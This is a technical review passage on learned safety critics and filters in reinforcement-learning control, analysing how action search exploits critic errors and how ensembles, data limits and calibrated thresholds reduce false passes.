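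*Deep QP Safety Filter* (Kim and Kim, 2026) also learns a reachability-based filter without a model. Zhang and colleagues say that both it and *Safety with Agency* still sample or optimise while the machine is running, and expect this to become difficult as the number of controls grows.

### Running a filter that nothing checks

On FAITH's humanoid, only the task policy and the filter run. The critic is used only in training, so the trained filter returns an action without a score, whereas a search that accepts an action has at least a passing score for it.

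For some states, no amount of training can fix this. When the obstacle is straight ahead, steering is safe at or below −0.4 and at or above 0.4. A filter that leaves safe proposals alone outputs −0.5 for a proposal of −0.5 and 0.5 for a proposal of 0.5. The usual neural networks are continuous functions, so as the proposal moves from −0.5 to 0.5, the output must pass through the unsafe values between −0.4 and 0.4. Some proposals will therefore always lead to a collision. Longer training can narrow the range of these proposals, but the range will probably lie near straight ahead, where a policy that normally drives straight tends to make its proposals. A search can jump from one side to the other, so it doesn't have this problem.

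Training also fixes the network's threshold. A search can be made more cautious by comparing the same scores with a different threshold, as SQRL did in the lava task. FAITH would have to retrain its filter or give it the threshold as an additional input. When no action passes, a search returns an empty result, which the controller can use to sound an alarm or stop the task. FAITH's filter instead shifts smoothly to limiting damage, without signaling the change.

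One extra critic call would restore most of this. The controller could score the filter's output and, if it fails, score the safety actor's action too. With the arm's timings, both scores and the actor's pass would take about 1.3 ms, well within the 7 ms that remain. The controller could also score the original proposal first and skip the filter if the proposal passes, which would guarantee that accepted actions go through unchanged. This check only finds cases where the filter missed the accepted set, and it doesn't correct errors in the critic. In the car experiment, the search checked every action against the critic and still had more failures than the filter, which checked none.

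The networks can also be checked before they run. *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks* (2025) describes a procedure that finds states where the critic breaks the conditions for a valid filter, retrains the critic on them, and repeats until it finds none. It then trains a policy to output the action the critic rates safest and verifies the policy and the critic together. A valid critic needs some passing action to exist in the next state, so the verifier can test the policy's action instead of searching all of them. This test is easier to carry out but stricter, since it fails if the policy's action doesn't pass, even when another action would. Checking the next state presumably requires a model of the dynamics, though, at least during verification.

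## How the search finds actions the critic wrongly rates safe

A more thorough search finds actions with better scores, but this makes the machine safer only where the critic's scores are right. Where they are wrong, the search is also more likely to find a falsely safe action, meaning an unsafe action that passes the check, and the controller then executes it.

### Why the top-rated candidate is overrated

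Suppose the controller scores $N$ equally safe candidates, each with true value $q$. The critic gives candidate $i$ the score $q+e_i$, where the errors $e_i$ are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The score of a randomly chosen candidate is therefore as likely to be too high as too low. But the safest-action rule picks the candidate with the highest score, which is the one with the largest $e_i$ because all the candidates have the same true value.

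The largest of $N$ errors is below a value only if all $N$ errors are, so its distribution is the $N$th power of the distribution of one error. On average, the executed action is therefore overrated by

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_i e_i\big] = \sigma\, m_N, \qquad m_N = \int x\,N\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{N-1}\,dx,$$

where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and the cumulative distribution of the standard normal. The table gives $m_N$, along with a probability that the next subsection derives.

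| Candidates | 1 | 10 | 100 | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average overrating of the top candidate, in standard deviations | 0 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| Chance of at least one false pass, if each candidate has a 1% chance | 1% | 10% | 63% | 87% | over 99.9% |

The overrating grows slowly with the number of candidates $N$, averaging at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$, but it can be enough for an unsafe action to pass the threshold. In the state from the braking example, coasting has a true value of −0.046. Suppose every candidate coasts and the candidates differ only in how they move an arm mounted on the cart, which doesn't affect the stopping distance. If the critic's errors have a standard deviation of 0.02, the highest score among 10 candidates is about −0.015, which fails a threshold of zero. Among 100 candidates it is about +0.004, so the search accepts an action that makes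 the cart hit the wall.

Searching more candidates can still make the executed action safer on average, even though the critic overrates it. If the candidates' true values also vary, with standard deviation $\tau$, the top score lies $m_N\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$ above the average, and a fraction $\tau^2/(\tau^2+\sigma^2)$ of that gain is an increase in true value. With $\tau=\sigma$, the true value rises by half as much as the score.

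Searching more candidates makes the chosen action more likely to be unsafe when a few of the critic's errors are much larger than the real differences between actions. Suppose 99% of the candidates are safe and score at most 0.05, while the other 1% are unsafe but score 0.1. The search picks an unsafe candidate whenever the batch contains one, so the chosen action is unsafe 1% of the time with a single random draw, about 10% of the time with 10 draws, and about 63% of the time with 100.

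### False passes in states without a safe action

Now take a state in which every action is unsafe and the critic wrongly accepts 1% of them. The chance that a search of 200 independent candidates returns at least one false pass is

$$1-0.99^{200} \approx 0.87.$$

This is the formula for an empty search from the section on drawing actions. Here, though, an empty search is the correct result, and more draws make it less likely.

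A false pass also stops the controller from using its fallback. When the mass is at 0.5 with speed 1.05, it can't avoid the wall. If coasting passes and the controller coasts for just one step, the lowest possible impact speed rises from 0.32 to 0.56. The damage can be worse if a safe action exists but all the candidates lie close to an unsafe proposal. In this example, a controller that checks only the proposal switches to its safety actor 99% of the time. One that also scores 100 noisy copies of the proposal switches only about 36% of the time, and otherwise executes an unsafe copy.

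When some actions are safe, rejection sampling executes an unsafe action with probability $q/(p+q)$, where $p$ is the share of draws that are safe and accepted and $q$ is the share that are unsafe but accepted. In the braking example, 26.3% of the accelerations are safe. If the critic accepts all of these and mistakenly accepts another 1% of the range, 3.7% of accepted actions are unsafe. One step after braking at −0.5, only 1.5% of the range is safe, and the same 1% error makes 40% of accepted actions unsafe. The critic is therefore much less reliable when few actions are safe, which is when the controller most depends on it.

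An error rate tested on single actions doesn't carry over to a search. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) uses conformal calibration, scoring unsafe actions held out of training and setting the threshold so that a further unsafe action has at most a chosen chance of passing. The guarantee assumes that this further action comes from the same distribution as the held-out ones. The paper's filter fits that assumption because it checks one proposed action and hands control to a backup policy if the action fails. If a controller instead scored 200 candidates against a threshold calibrated to 1%, and the errors were independent, it could accept an unsafe action up to 87% of the time.

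### Errors that candidates share

A neural network's output changes gradually with the action, so it usually misjudges similar actions in similar ways. Suppose that 90% of the error variance is common to all candidates in a state. The candidates' individual errors then have a standard deviation of $0.32\sigma$, and the highest-rated of 100 is overrated by $0.8\sigma$ relative to the average candidate, instead of the $2.5\sigma$ expected if the errors were independent.

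The common part remains, however, and because it raises or lowers every score together, it can make a whole group of unsafe actions pass. If the critic is wrong about every action in 1% of states and right everywhere else, a search over 200 candidates has a false pass in 1% of states, the same as a single draw. The 87% figure applies to the other extreme, where falsely safe actions are scattered at random. Noisy copies of one proposal are probably closer to the first case, and draws spread over the whole action space closer to the second.

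Shared errors also persist over time, because the state changes little between control steps. A critic that wrongly rates coasting safe now will probably do so again a tenth of a second later, when there is less room to brake.

Some errors are shared across actions because the critic's input lacks necessary information. Mootz and colleagues study filters that read a latent, the compressed description that an encoder network produces from camera images. If the encoder maps a safe and an unsafe state to the same latent, any filter that reads it rates an action the same in both states, and for some actions one of those ratings must be wrong. In their example, a robot pushes a ball past a block, and the same push can be safe or hazardous depending on where the block sits. If the encoder drops the block's position, the filter can't tell a safe scene from a hazardous one, however many pushes the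 controller scores.

Mootz and colleagues measure this by grouping similar latents and actions into cells and counting the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains an unsafe one. A filter that treats all transitions in a cell the same way must refuse at least this share of the safe ones to catch every recorded unsafe one. In their navigation task, an encoder trained only on safety labels had the lowest share of the three designs they compared, and its filter refused the fewest safe actions. But no encoder can recover what the camera didn't record. When Tabbara and colleagues' robot arm and an obstacle overlapped in the main camera view, the image didn't show whether they were touching or one was behind the other.

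### Which errors each selection rule finds

The nearest-safe rule selects an action at the edge of the accepted set, where a small error can turn a failing score into a passing one. In the braking example, braking at −0.3 has a true value of −0.017, so an error of 0.017 makes it pass. If the proposal is to coast, the nearest-safe rule then selects −0.3 instead of the correct −0.474. The safest-action rule would need an error of 0.066 to select −0.3, because that action would have to score higher than full braking.

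More candidates can make the nearest-safe rule worse even when the critic is right on average. Suppose the candidates are evenly spaced from −1 to 1 and each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.01. The rule then executes an unsafe action 28% of the time with 21 candidates and more than 99% of the time with 201. This happens because dozens of slightly unsafe candidates lie between the proposal and the true boundary when there are 201, and the critic has to wrongly rate only one of them safe. The executed action is then typically around −0.36, and the mass hits the wall at a speed of about 0.15 even if it brakes fully from the next step on. With the same errors, the safest-action rule brakes at about −0.95, which is safe.

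The nearest-safe rule does better than the safest-action rule if the critic has one large error far from the proposal. Suppose the critic scores an acceleration of 0.6 at +0.1, when the true value is −0.108. The safest-action rule executes this acceleration because it has the highest score, and the mass hits the wall at a speed of at least 0.46. The nearest-safe rule still brakes at −0.474, because that is closer to the proposal, coasting, than 0.6 is. The nearest-safe rule is thus prone to small, common errors with mild consequences, while the safest-action rule is prone to rare errors that can be very large.

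The highest-task-value rule also often picks unsafe actions that the critic wrongly rates safe. A safety constraint is only necessary if some unsafe actions are good for the task, so an unsafe action wrongly rated safe often has the highest task value. If the task rewards speed, this rule also accelerates at 0.6.

### Gradient steps as an attack on the critic

An adversarial attacker computes how an image classifier's output depends on each pixel, then changes all the pixels slightly in the direction that pushes the classifier toward a wrong answer. Gradient search on a safety critic does the same calculation with the action as the input. The critic's score is the true value plus an error, and the search follows the gradient of their sum, so it can raise the score by increasing either one.

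The more coordinates an action has, the more a search can raise the critic's error. Suppose that near the current action the error rises or falls with slope $w$ in each of $d$ coordinates. A step that moves each coordinate up or down by $\eta$ at random changes the error by about $\sqrt{d}\,\eta w$, because most of the contributions cancel. A step that moves every coordinate by $\eta$ in the direction that raises the error changes it by $d\,\eta w$, which is 5.4 times as much for a humanoid with 29 joints. Attacks on images can use changes too small to see because images have many thousands of inputs. An action has far fewer coordinates, but a gradient search can move each of them a long way.

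Evidence of this comes from task critics. In *Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, repeated gradient steps produced the actions with the highest predicted values of the methods compared, and also the actions farthest from the training data. The paper's own method uses the critic's gradient only while a policy trained to imitate the data is generating the action. It outperformed earlier methods that improve actions at run time, even though its predicted values were lower than those from repeated gradient steps.

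The paper also shows that the critic's gradient can be wrong even when its scores for finished actions are right. The paper's policy starts from random noise and turns it into an action over several steps, but the critic was trained only on finished actions. In a one-dimensional example with a known best action, following the critic's gradient at the unfinished actions led to the wrong action at every strength tested.

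A safety actor or a filter network like FAITH's trains on the same gradient, so it can also learn to output actions the critic wrongly rates safe, even without any search at run time.

### Where the errors come from

A critic is most likely to be wrong about actions that its training data don't contain. The critic in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* saw too few task-like actions, and Zhang and colleagues found the reverse problem with FAITH. They normally let the safety actor control the system in some training episodes, but they also tested using the filtered task policy in all of them. On the double integrator, this reduced the share of safe runs from 100% to 83.87%, with a standard deviation of 27.92 points over three seeds. These figures imply that two seeds stayed at about 100% and one fell to about 52%. The return hardly changed, so task performance would not have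 revealed the bad critic. On the car, the share of safe runs fell to 97.66%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the critic had to score actions outside its data, though they did not measure its errors directly.

Failures are also rare in most datasets, and cautious data collection makes them rarer. If one transition in a thousand leads to a failure, a failure-probability critic that always outputs zero has an average squared error of only 0.001. Training can therefore reach a low loss with a critic that rates every action safe. *Safe-Support Q-Learning* collects no unsafe transitions and acknowledges that its Q-function therefore doesn't distinguish safe from risky behaviour.

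The critic's training labels can also be wrong. Tabbara and colleagues tested whether vision-language models, which answer questions about images, could label failures automatically. They showed eleven models 250 images in which the robot had broken a stated rule and 250 in which it had not. The most accurate model recognised 95% of the harmless images but only 56% of the failures, and two models recognised no failures. A critic trained on the best model's labels would have learned that nearly half of the failures were safe, so they trained their critics on exact positions from the simulator instead.

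Unfamiliar objects cause errors even when the labels are exact. With the same critic and nearest-safe search, the arm hit a named obstacle in 26% of Safe Grab runs with familiar objects and in 52% of runs with objects not seen in training. The filter also blocked contact with harmless objects more often in the runs with unfamiliar objects, so it had not simply become more permissive.

### How the Bellman target spreads errors

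Training adds to the errors because the target for a reachability critic contains a maximisation over the next action, so the selection effect recurs at every update. Suppose the current margin is 0.4 and the best true value at the next state is −0.05, so a crash is unavoidable from there. With $\gamma=0.99$ the correct target is −0.046. If the critic wrongly scores one action at the next state at +0.05, the target becomes +0.054, and the network learns to rate the current action safe too. Later updates carry the error back to earlier states.

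Overestimation in this critic's targets is limited because a target never exceeds the current margin. A Q-function for rewards has no such limit. The failure-probability target has no maximisation, but selection can still bias it if the next action must be one the critic rates safe, as in the critic that Srinivasan and colleagues define. Actions whose risk the critic underestimates are more likely to be rated safe, and their low scores then enter the targets.

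The problem long predates safety critics. In 1993, Sebastian Thrun and Anton Schwartz showed that the maximum in Q-learning turns errors that average zero into a systematic overestimate. If $m$ actions are equally good and the errors are uniformly distributed between $-b$ and $b$, the target is too high by $\gamma b\,(m-1)/(m+1)$ on average. With ten actions and $\gamma=0.99$, this is 81% of the largest possible error. In 2010, Hado van Hasselt's double Q-learning reduced the bias by using one Q-function to choose the action and another to score it.

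In 2019, Scott Fujimoto, David Meger and Doina Precup described a related problem in offline learning, where a program learns from a fixed dataset without acting. The training targets depend on the values of next actions that the dataset doesn't contain, so the network has to guess them. They called the resulting error extrapolation error. In one of their experiments, an agent learned much worse than another that used the same algorithm and data but had chosen the actions itself. An agent that takes an overrated action sees the outcome and can correct the score, which an offline agent can't do. When the score is a safety estimate, though, taking the action can cause a crash.

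*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about a critic that predicts the worst future violation. Taking the minimum over all possible actions includes actions outside the dataset, which leads the critic to underestimate the hazard.

A limited search during training has the opposite effect, because a target that misses the best next action makes the state look more dangerous than it is. However, *Safe Score Matching* warns that errors in a learned critic can undo this caution by making the estimate wrong in either direction. Using more candidates in the target reduces the error from missed actions but makes the critic overrate safety more.

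### Experiments that vary the search effort

This has rarely been tested directly. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to compare a safety critic's scores for the selected actions with how safe those actions actually were, at several levels of search effort. A few papers vary the number of candidates and report the real outcomes, with mixed results.

More search helped in two studies. Keswani and colleagues used a fixed dataset to train a reward critic, a hazard critic and a network that generates candidate actions. Raising the number of candidates from 1 to 64 on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, reduced the measured cost of violations from 0.50 to 0.31. In *Safe Score Matching*, going from 8 to 32 candidates removed the remaining violations. Both methods keep their candidates close to what a trained policy would do, and Keswani and colleagues' generator also learned to reproduce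 the dataset's actions, for which the critics have the most evidence. These results therefore support searching more among familiar actions, but provide little evidence about searching the whole action space.

*Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found no clear trend. Its network receives a target reward and a target cost and outputs an action, so each pair of targets gives one candidate, and learned Q-functions guide the choice. The results on a dense-traffic driving task were:

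| Candidates | 1 | 10 | 30 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Cost | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.80 |

The paper describes an improvement followed by a decline, which it attributes to biased Q-functions. But the reward changes by at most 0.04, and the reported spreads are 0.02 to 0.04. The search with the most candidates had the lowest cost. The table doesn't show whether the search exploited the critic.

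The result closest to showing that the search exploits the critic's errors comes from *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026). Its controller has a cost budget for each episode and samples candidate actions from a policy. One version removes candidates whose predicted future cost exceeds the remaining budget. In two locomotion tasks, sampling more candidates in this version raised both the return and the actual cost. Kwon and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off in which the controller more often finds a candidate that fits the budget and less often falls back to the lowest-cost action, so both return and cost rise. Selecting actions whose cost the critic underestimates would produce the same pattern. Comparing predicted and actual cost at each number of candidates would separate the two explanations.

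Their theorem bounds how far the budget margin can shrink in one step, up to two error terms. One of these is the amount by which the critic's predicted cost for the executed action falls short of the immediate cost plus the predicted cost afterwards. The bound holds for any action, but a filter that accepts actions with low predicted cost tends to choose those for which this term is large, which could weaken the guarantee.

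Sampling more actions for a task critic to choose from gives diminishing returns but no clear harm at these batch sizes. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) sampled between 2 and 32 actions from a robot policy and executed the one with the highest task value. The average success rate over four tasks and three seeds was highest at 32 actions, but only marginally higher than at 8 or 16. If the scores were accurate and the candidates' values normally distributed, the best of 32 would average 2.1 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.4 for the best of 8. Success rates may not rise in proportion to value, so the small gain doesn't prove that the critic overrated its top choices.

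Comparisons of selection methods are also inconclusive. Tabbara and colleagues' two rules led to almost the same number of collisions. On the car, FAITH's search failed more often than the trained filter, but it used only one batch size.

A simulator would allow a direct test because it can return to the same state many times. From each state, the controller would select an action from 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 candidates, execute it and then follow the safety actor. The error is the difference between the critic's score for that action and the discounted worst margin on the resulting path. If selection is the cause, the average error should grow with the number of candidates, while the error for randomly chosen actions in the same states stays the same.

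## Making the critic and the search harder to fool

Designers can let fewer unsafe actions pass as safe by changing how they train the critic, which candidates they allow, or where they set the threshold. Most of these changes shrink the accepted set, so they also reject some safe actions. Oh and colleagues prove that a safety filter doesn't lower the best possible return, but they assume the filter leaves every safe action unchanged, so the guarantee may not hold when the filter rejects some of them. In a state with few safe actions, rejecting any of them can also leave the search with no action to execute.

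### Training the critic to overestimate risk

CSC, the method that executes the lowest-risk draw of 100, trains its failure-probability critic with a loss that has three terms:

$$-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal D,\,a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)] \;+\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}[Q(s,a)] \;+\; \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big].$$

Here $\mathcal D$ is the recorded data, $\pi$ the current policy and $y$ the usual training target. Minimising the first term raises the estimated risk of the actions the policy would take, minimising the second lowers the estimated risk of the recorded actions, and the third is the ordinary prediction error. Bharadhwaj and colleagues adapted the idea from conservative Q-learning, a method for learning from fixed datasets, and reversed the signs because a safety critic should err towards overestimating risk.

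If the network could fit every score separately, we could solve for the result. Let $\beta(a\mid s)$ be the probability of an action in the recorded data. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

$$Q(s,a) = y(s,a) + \alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\beta(a\mid s)} - 1\right).$$

The estimated risk goes up for actions that the policy takes more often than they appear in the data, and down for actions it takes less often. Averaged over the policy's actions, the shift is never negative, so the estimates are conservative on average. But they aren't conservative for every action, and a search depends on the individual scores.

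Suppose that in the braking example the recorded accelerations are spread evenly from −1 to 1, the policy has mean −0.6 and standard deviation 0.2, and $\alpha=0.5$, as in CSC. Suppose also that the targets are exactly right, so they are 0 for a safe acceleration and $0.99^8=0.92$ for coasting, which leads to a crash in eight steps. Bharadhwaj and colleagues cap the critic at 1.

| Acceleration | −1 | −0.6 | 0 |
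|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under the policy, relative to the data | 0.54 | 3.99 | 0.04 |
| Correct score | 0 | 0 | 0.92 |
| Score after the shift | −0.23 | 1 | 0.44 |

Braking at −0.6 is safe, but it now scores as a certain crash, riskier than coasting. With a threshold of zero, only accelerations below about −0.93 pass, which is 3% of the range instead of 26.3%. The loss can also let unsafe actions through. It lowers a score by up to $\alpha$, so an action with a true risk of 0.4 passes if the policy almost never takes it. The policy rarely draws such actions, but a controller that executes the lowest-scoring of 100 draws will pick one when it appears.

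In CSC's training, the shift is probably much smaller. CSC limits each policy update to a Kullback-Leibler divergence (a measure of how far two distributions differ) of 0.01. If the recorded actions come from the previous policy, the average shift is about $0.5\times0.02=0.01$. This may be why Bharadhwaj and colleagues saw nearly the same performance with $\alpha$ at 0.05, 0.5 and 5. The experiments therefore provide little evidence of how much of CSC's safety comes from the conservative loss.

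### What the CSC bound assumes

Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the failure probability of the policy after each update is at most

$$\chi + \zeta + \frac{\kappa-\Delta}{1-\gamma}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{1-\gamma}\,\sqrt{2\delta}.$$

The tolerated failure rate is $\chi$, and $\zeta$ is the error from estimating the old policy's failure rate with a limited number of episodes. On average, the critic overestimates how much riskier the chosen actions are than the policy's usual ones by $\Delta$. The term $\kappa$ accounts for the change in the policy and depends on the divergence limit $\delta$ and on $\epsilon_C$, the largest average increase or decrease in risk that the new policy causes in any state.

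To keep the failure probability below $\chi$, the overestimate $\Delta$ has to outweigh $\kappa$. With their values of $\gamma=0.99$ and $\delta=0.01$, this requires $\Delta > 14\,\epsilon_C$. They bound $\epsilon_C$ by 2, so $\Delta$ would have to exceed 28, although the critic's scores can't exceed 1. Even if the divergence limit held in every state and not just on average, which would bound $\epsilon_C$ by about 0.07, the critic would still have to overestimate by 0.99 and would reject practically everything. At these settings the formula doesn't rule out any failure rate.

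The proof also assumes that every executed action scored below the threshold, which is false whenever all 100 draws fail. Bharadhwaj and colleagues say that this breaks the guarantee early in training but that the guarantee holds for most of the rest. Their measured failure rates did fall below the limit, but the theorem can't explain this. Under a further theorem, total failures over training grow only with the square root of the number of samples if $\chi$ shrinks on a set schedule. That bound also depends on the number of states and actions, which is infinite for continuous control.

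### Requiring several critics to agree

An ensemble is a group of critics trained separately, usually from different random starting weights. The most cautious way to combine $k$ reachability critics is to use the lowest score:

$$Q_{\min}(s,a)=\min_{i\le k} Q_i(s,a).$$

An action passes only if all $k$ critics accept it, so the accepted set is the overlap of the critics' accepted sets. If each critic wrongly accepts an unsafe action with probability $p$, and their errors are independent, all of them do so with probability $p^k$.

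The next table uses the previous section's state, where every action is unsafe and each critic wrongly accepts 1% of them. The search scores 200 candidates. The third row assumes that the whole ensemble shares a fifth of each critic's false passes.

| Critics that must agree | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False pass in the search, independent critics | 87% | 2% | 0.02% | practically never |
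| False pass in the search, a fifth of errors shared | 87% | 34% | 33% | 33% |
| Safe action refused, if each critic refuses 5% | 5% | 10% | 14% | 23% |

Adding a second critic nearly solves the problem when the critics' errors are independent, and still helps a lot when they share errors. With shared errors, though, each further critic only adds refusals, because voting can't remove a mistake that all the critics make.

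Critics trained on the same data are prone to the same mistakes. If no recorded transition shows a certain kind of failure, every critic has to extrapolate, and similar networks tend to extrapolate alike. The wrong labels and missing camera information described in the previous section also cause errors across the whole ensemble. Ensembles are better at catching ripples, which differ from network to network.

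A shared training target can also link the critics. In 2022 Kamyar Ghasemipour, Shixiang Gu and Ofir Nachum showed that, for critics that estimate task reward, training every ensemble member on one shared pessimistic target can make the estimates too optimistic. They recommended giving each member its own target. Zhang and colleagues cite this work when they suggest using ensembles to make FAITH's critic more accurate.

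If an action is judged by the lowest score in the ensemble, a single bad critic can reject it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) reduces this effect by using the conditional value at risk, the average over the most pessimistic share of the ensemble. Suppose five critics estimate the probability of staying safe as 0.97, 0.95, 0.94, 0.90 and 0.60. The plain average is 0.87, the lowest score is 0.60, and the average of the worst two is 0.75. With a threshold of 0.7, the action passes if the worst two scores are averaged but fails if only the lowest is used.

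Their critic predicts whether a four-legged robot will get through the next $H$ steps without a terminating failure, such as a fall. They report clearly higher success rates than ordinary reinforcement learning under noise, pushes and rough terrain, with competitive returns. Because the critic, the filter and the policy's training all differ in that comparison, we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from the ensemble. When they varied $H$, longer horizons caught more of the slowly developing failures but made the critic harder to train and could make the filter too cautious in unfamiliar conditions.

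Kwon and colleagues use the highest predicted cost in their ensemble, then avoid a hard cutoff altogether. By default their controller draws from the candidates with weights

$$w(a) = \exp\big(-[\,Q^{+}(s,a) - B\,]^+\big),$$

where $Q^+$ is the highest predicted cost and $B$ the remaining cost budget. A candidate within the budget has weight 1, and one that exceeds it by 3 has weight 0.05. This avoids refusing an action because of a tiny critic error, but it weakens the protection when good candidates are scarce. If 10 candidates fit the budget and 190 exceed it by 3, the controller picks one of the 190 almost half the time. Their hard and soft versions performed similarly in most environments. Compared with the same kind of policy without the added check, the soft version had a higher return on four of five benchmarks after a short adaptation period, and an equal or lower average cost on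 all five.

An ensemble of $k$ critics multiplies the number of critic calls by $k$. A GPU can evaluate all the critics on all the candidates in one batch, so the added delay may be small.

### Staying close to recorded actions

A critic is most reliable for actions that resemble its training data, so the controller can limit the search to those. With a hard limit, the accepted set becomes

$$\{\,a : Q(s,a)\ge\varepsilon \ \text{ and }\ \beta(a\mid s)\ge b\,\},$$

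where $b$ is the lowest probability density at which an action counts as familiar. The controller can also get much of this effect by drawing its candidates from the task policy, as SQRL and CSC do, or from a network trained to imitate the recorded actions.

A softer version subtracts a penalty that grows as an action becomes rarer in the data. The search then maximises

$$Q(s,a) + \lambda \ln\beta(a\mid s).$$

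In the previous section, a critic that wrongly scored an acceleration of 0.6 at +0.1 made the safest-action rule drive the mass into the wall. Suppose the recorded accelerations have mean −0.5 and standard deviation 0.3, and $\lambda=0.02$. The penalty at 0.6 is then 0.134 higher than at the most common action, which more than cancels the false score. The search instead picks −0.91, which is safe.

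The same rule fails if the recorded behaviour was reckless. If the recorded accelerations centre on 0 with a standard deviation of 0.2, the search chooses −0.20 even with an exact critic, and the mass hits the wall. The critic has evidence about familiar actions, but that evidence may show that they are dangerous. With a hard limit, the search would probably find nothing and use its fallback, which at least gives the controller a chance to brake.

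*Safe-Support Q-Learning* (April 2026) makes the data limit the main source of safety. It starts from a behaviour policy $\pi_b$, such as a hand-written controller with some randomness added, and assumes that its runs stay inside a safe set. After training a Q-function for task reward, it derives the policy

$$\pi(a\mid s) \propto \pi_b(a\mid s)\,\exp\big(Q(s,a)/\lambda\big).$$

There is no safety critic and no threshold. An action that the behaviour policy takes one time in a thousand needs a task value about $6.9\lambda$ higher than a routine action's to become equally likely. The limit therefore weakens as the critic's errors grow relative to $\lambda$. Overrating an action by $10\lambda$ makes it about 22,000 times more likely than it should be, which more than cancels the thousandfold penalty for being rare.

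The paper tested the method on FrozenLake, a grid of 16 squares with holes to avoid, and on CartPole, where a cart balances a pole. On FrozenLake, the method learned faster and more steadily than ordinary Q-learning, and both improved on the behaviour policy. On CartPole, it kept the pole closer to upright than most competing methods that reached the same return. When the behaviour policy had to be estimated from a dataset and the actions were continuous, the method became too cautious and its returns were low, which the paper attributes to the poor estimate of the behaviour policy. Both tasks are small, and the assumption that the behaviour policy is already safe is much harder to meet on a walking robot.

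Zhang and colleagues use a data penalty in only part of FAITH. In the humanoid experiments, they penalise the safety actor for moving away from the recorded actions, because the critic's training target depends on the actor's choice. They did not report how the humanoid performs without the penalty.

### Recording more of the dangerous cases

Restricting the search to familiar actions doesn't make the critic more accurate on unfamiliar ones. The alternative is to collect data where the critic is unreliable. SQRL does this in pre-training by drawing actions that score just below its threshold. FAITH keeps a large store of past transitions, so that failures from early training remain available after the policy has learned to avoid them. It also lets the safety actor choose the actions in some episodes. Zhang and colleagues use those episodes to train the critic but not the task policy, whose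 updates need data from the task policy itself.

Replacing the safety actor's episodes with ordinary filtered ones lowered the share of safe runs from 100% to 83.87% on the double integrator and to 97.66% on Car-Circle. One of three seeds caused almost all of the drop on the double integrator. The Car-Circle figure and its spread are consistent with 9 failures in 384 runs, eight of them from a single seed. So in both systems, leaving out the safety actor's episodes seems to have produced an occasional bad critic, while the others stayed nearly perfect. A designer who trained three seeds could easily have missed the problem.

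Ju and colleagues store the transitions that lead to failures separately and draw a fixed share of every training batch from them. They argue that the critic would otherwise forget what failures look like as the policy improves and failures become rare. They also give less weight to failures that come many steps after a state, since it is less certain that the state caused them.

Oversampling failures inflates the critic's risk scores. Suppose one transition in 1,000 leads to a failure, but failures make up half of each training batch. The odds of failure in a batch are then 999 times the odds in the data, and a perfectly trained critic gives a true 1% risk a score of 91%. The ranking of actions doesn't change, so the safest-action rule is unaffected, but a threshold chosen for real probabilities would reject almost everything. The designer has to convert the scores back or choose the threshold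 after training.

### Choosing the threshold

The simplest countermeasure is a margin, which only requires a stricter threshold. In the braking example, the threshold of 0.024 from the comparison of selection rules reduces the accepted share of the acceleration range from 26.3% to 13.5%, so it rejects about half of the safe accelerations.

Conformal prediction chooses the margin from data. Take $n$ unsafe actions that the critic did not train on, score them, and set the threshold at the $m$th highest score, so that an action must score higher to pass. If a new unsafe action comes from the same distribution, it is equally likely to take any rank among the $n+1$ actions. It passes only if it is among the top $m$, so

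$$P(\text{a new unsafe action passes}) \le \frac{m}{n+1}.$$

If the threshold is the highest score among 99 held-out unsafe actions, a new unsafe action from the same distribution has at most a 1% chance of scoring above it. This holds for any critic, however bad, because a bad critic leads to a high threshold and many refusals.

As the previous section explained, this guarantee applies to a single checked action, not to one that a search selects for its high score. In the earlier example, all 100 candidates coast, with a true value of −0.046 and independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.02. A threshold of about 0.0005 limits false passes to 1% for a single candidate, but 63% of searches still contain a candidate that passes. Limiting false passes to 1% of searches requires a threshold of about 0.028. With that threshold, an exact critic would accept only 11% of the range.

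A designer can calibrate the threshold for the search in two ways. The first is to divide the allowed error among the candidates, which for 100 candidates and a 1% limit means 0.01% each. The 1% limit then holds even if the candidates' errors are related, but this method needs at least 9,999 held-out unsafe actions. The second is to calibrate on whole searches. In each of 99 held-out states, the designer runs the search exactly as the controller would and records the highest score of any unsafe candidate. If the threshold is the largest of these 99 scores, a new search has at most a 1% chance of containing an unsafe candidate that passes. This method takes less labelling, because the designer can check candidates from the top score downwards and stop at the first unsafe one. It also gives a lower threshold if the candidates share most of their errors.

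Both methods need to know which actions are unsafe, and without a simulator, crashing may be the only way to find out. They also assume that future states resemble the held-out states, but a new threshold changes the controller's actions and therefore the states it reaches. A gradient search increases the mismatch if the designer calibrated with randomly drawn actions. Even with a 1% limit on the chance of failure at each control step, most 100-step runs can still fail.

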